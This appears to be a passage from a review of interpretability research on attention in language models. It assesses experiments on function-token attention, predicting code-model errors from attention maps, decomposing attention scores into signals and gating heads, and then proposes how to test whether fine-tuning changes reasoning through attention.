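| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | no significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | worse, by up to 5.03 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | better at short distances, slightly worse at long ones |

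In OPT-1.3B, the average gain was 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens, and the average loss was 0.3 points at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. The researchers conclude that average attention mostly reflects a model's processing without determining it. They think function tokens help because of the information stored in their vectors, not because of how much attention they receive.

The evidence for such a broad conclusion is thin. All four pretrained models are small, with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and the two Llama models had only two runs each. The researchers confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so attention may have hardly changed at the longer distances, where they found little or no benefit.

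The rise was also surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight relative to other tokens by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If function tokens held a share $F$ of a row's attention beforehand, their weights should grow by a factor of

$$\frac{7.4}{1 + 6.4F}$$

For this to be only 1.2, $F$ would have to be about 0.8. Either function tokens already received most of the attention or the change didn't fully take effect.

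Dangal and Shakya also argue that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts. But in their main comparison, the model whose attention fell less also retrieved more facts. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 90% from its level at five tokens in Llama 3.2 1B and by 82% in OPT-1.3B. OPT ranked the right name first in 84.0% of trials, compared with 58.5% for Llama. Their stronger evidence is that OPT's retrieval improved with distance, from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80, while its attention fell. However, greater distance also put more space between the competing facts, which may have made the task easier.

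In another small experiment, average attention also failed to show which text affected the model's behavior. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the effects of inserting five texts into a model's context. In the 36 matched cases, the text that received the most attention had no effect on behavior. The only text that had an effect ranked third in attention, slightly behind another text with no effect. The paper averaged attention across all the heads in one layer, so it could have missed a single head that mattered.

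More specific changes to attention have had clearer effects. Cho and colleagues improved answers by training heads to attend to the right labels, and Jin and colleagues reduced accuracy to around chance by blocking attention to the line a program refers to. The failure of a general increase in attention to function words is therefore little evidence about whether attention to an antecedent matters.

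### Predicting mistakes from attention maps

Attention maps contain some information about whether a model's answer is right. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) studied StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, as the models filled in missing pieces of Java programs. They trained a vision model to recognize attention maps as images, then grouped each head's maps by similar patterns. A second program used the groups to predict whether StarCoder2's answers were correct.

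Half of the examples had correct answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictions were right roughly 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. They were most accurate about where a line should end, at just over 70% in the largest model.

The task closest to reference was choosing the right identifier, such as the name of a variable used earlier in the program. The method's accuracy on this task was only 55% to 60%, so the shapes of the attention maps reveal little about whether the model has picked the right name. The method also ignores which words or symbols occupy each position, so it can detect a diagonal line or a square but can't distinguish attention to the right variable from attention to another one in a similar place.

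Such a prediction doesn't show that the pattern caused the mistake. An unusual program could produce both strange attention maps and a wrong answer. Katzy and colleagues therefore switched off the heads most useful for predicting mistakes. In the best case, the model got a net 271 more of the 2,000 examples right, a gain of 13.6%. They had chosen 1,000 examples that the model originally got right and 1,000 that it got wrong, so the gain on ordinary code could be quite different.

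When Katzy and colleagues switched off a few attention heads, accuracy improved regardless of whether those heads' patterns had pointed toward right or wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't support a simple division into helpful and harmful attention patterns. Accuracy collapsed when they switched off too many. They suspect that removing a few heads settles a competition between circuits, while removing many destroys the last circuit that can do the task.

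### Finding what makes a head attend

Even if the model relies on a link between "it" and "trophy", the attention weight doesn't show why the head made that link. The head might respond to similar meaning, to grammatical number or to the role of "trophy" as the subject. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, developed a way to find the information responsible for such a link.

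Their method breaks the combined query-key matrix $W$ into pairs of directions. Apart from scaling, the score becomes a sum:

$$s_{ij} \propto \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot a_k)(x_j \cdot b_k)$$

The directions $a_k$ and $b_k$ describe the features the head responds to in the two tokens, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pair. Usually only a few pairs account for most of a score. The vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ are sums of what earlier components added, so the method can trace each part of the score to the components it came from. Franco and Crovella call these pieces of information "signals" and look for a small set without which the head wouldn't have attended to the token.

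In the first example of the trophy sentence, "trophy", "suitcase" and "because" had scores of 2, 1 and 0, which gave "trophy" a weight of 0.67. Suppose that a signal marking the subject of the previous clause contributes 1.5 to the score of "trophy". Removing that signal lowers the score to 0.5 and the weight to 0.31, so the signal accounts for much of the link. If removing a signal for similar meaning barely changed the weight, semantic proximity would be unlikely to explain the link.

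Franco and Crovella report in their presentation of the work that removing the signals from a model also affected its performance, even though its internal vectors stayed very similar. The signals therefore influence the model's answers as well as its attention maps. The researchers also found signals that create attention sinks.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) improved the original method by calculating the effect on the actual attention weight, including competition from other tokens. They tested it on sentences like the one about Mark, Rebecca and the flowers. The average circuit in Gemma 2 2B shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 components and 215 connections, while still accounting for the attention weights it was meant to explain. Many of the components in the earlier circuits were probably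 unnecessary.

The researchers then had another language model describe the signals. By their statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had a description that fit better than chance, compared with 31% in Gemma 2 2B. Fitting better than chance is a weak standard, and most of Gemma's signals did not meet it. GPT-2 also used different signals depending on the order of the names, so a result from one sentence pattern may not apply to another.

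Comparing signals before and after fine-tuning would test the claimed shift better than comparing attention weights alone. If a head attended from "the animal" to "the dog" because of a signal for similar meaning before fine-tuning and a signal for shared identity afterwards, that would be evidence of a shift even if the attention weight stayed the same.

### Finding which heads a task needs

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, looked for the attention heads that a model needs for a task. They froze the model and multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They then adjusted the gates to make the model predict correct answers as well as possible.

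A gate near 1 could mean that the head helps or that it makes no difference. To distinguish these cases, Nam and colleagues adjusted the gates under slight pressure toward 1 and, separately, toward 0. The gate of a helpful head stays near 1 even under pressure toward 0, the gate of an interfering head stays near 0 even under pressure toward 1, and the gate of an irrelevant head follows the pressure in both cases.

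Which heads helped varied widely between runs. For grammar tasks in Llama 3.2 3B, 68% of heads helped in at least one of ten runs, but only 1.5% helped in all of them. The model seems to have many sets of heads that are each sufficient for the task, so whether a head matters depends on which others are active. A researcher who switches off one reference head and sees no effect can't conclude that the model never uses it.

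The study includes one pair of models that differ by fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 3B and its instruction-tuned version. For mathematics, the share of heads that helped in every run fell from 24.6% in the original to 18.3% in the tuned model, while the share that interfered in at least one run rose from 13.8% to 47.2%. These changes may reflect a difference in style more than in mathematical ability, because the gates learned to predict solutions from one dataset, and instruction tuning may have taught the model to write solutions differently.

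Nam and colleagues could also suppress one way of doing a task in the instruction-tuned model while preserving another. With one set of gates, the model's accuracy at turning singular nouns into plurals fell from 98% to 0% when the prompt gave instructions, but only to 92% when the prompt gave examples. Separating the two worked less well for some other tasks.

These gates control a head's whole output, so they don't test its attention weights separately from its values. The researchers note that their method identifies which heads matter but not why. It could still help choose which attention maps to examine, since a change in a head that isn't needed for the task is unlikely to explain better answers.

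### What a before-and-after map needs

A changed attention map supports a claim about reasoning only when combined with an experiment that alters the fine-tuned model's attention weights and leaves its value vectors alone. Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy on questions about pronouns from 70% to 85%. A researcher could run the fine-tuned model with the original model's attention weights in the heads that changed. If accuracy falls to 72%, most of the improvement depends on the new weights. If it falls only to 84%, the change in the map is mostly a side effect.

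Some of the damage could come from a mismatch between the fine-tuned values and the original weights, which didn't develop together. Making a similar swap in other heads and testing sentences without pronouns would show how much damage such a mismatch causes by itself.

Swapping whole rows also changes attention to sinks and punctuation, so a test of the claimed shift should move weight only between the antecedent and the word of similar meaning. For example, if the fine-tuned model gives "Rex" 0.30 and "cat" 0.05, and the original model gave them 0.10 and 0.25, the researcher could restore the original two weights and keep the others, so the row would still add up to 1. If the model then answered more often that the cat had barked, this would be good evidence that it relied on the shift.

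The researcher also has to confirm that the attended position contains the right information. Replacing "Rex" with "Max" should change what the head passes on from that position, and the model's answer should change with it. If the same information reaches the answer through the position of a comma, the test has to include attention to the comma.

Other heads may compensate for an altered one, so the experiment should alter several heads together and compare the result with altering the same number of randomly chosen heads. It should also use several fine-tuned copies of the model, including some trained on a control task. For multi-step reasoning, the researcher would have to test the link at each step, since a model may use attention to find the cause in a story and still reach its conclusion by a shortcut.
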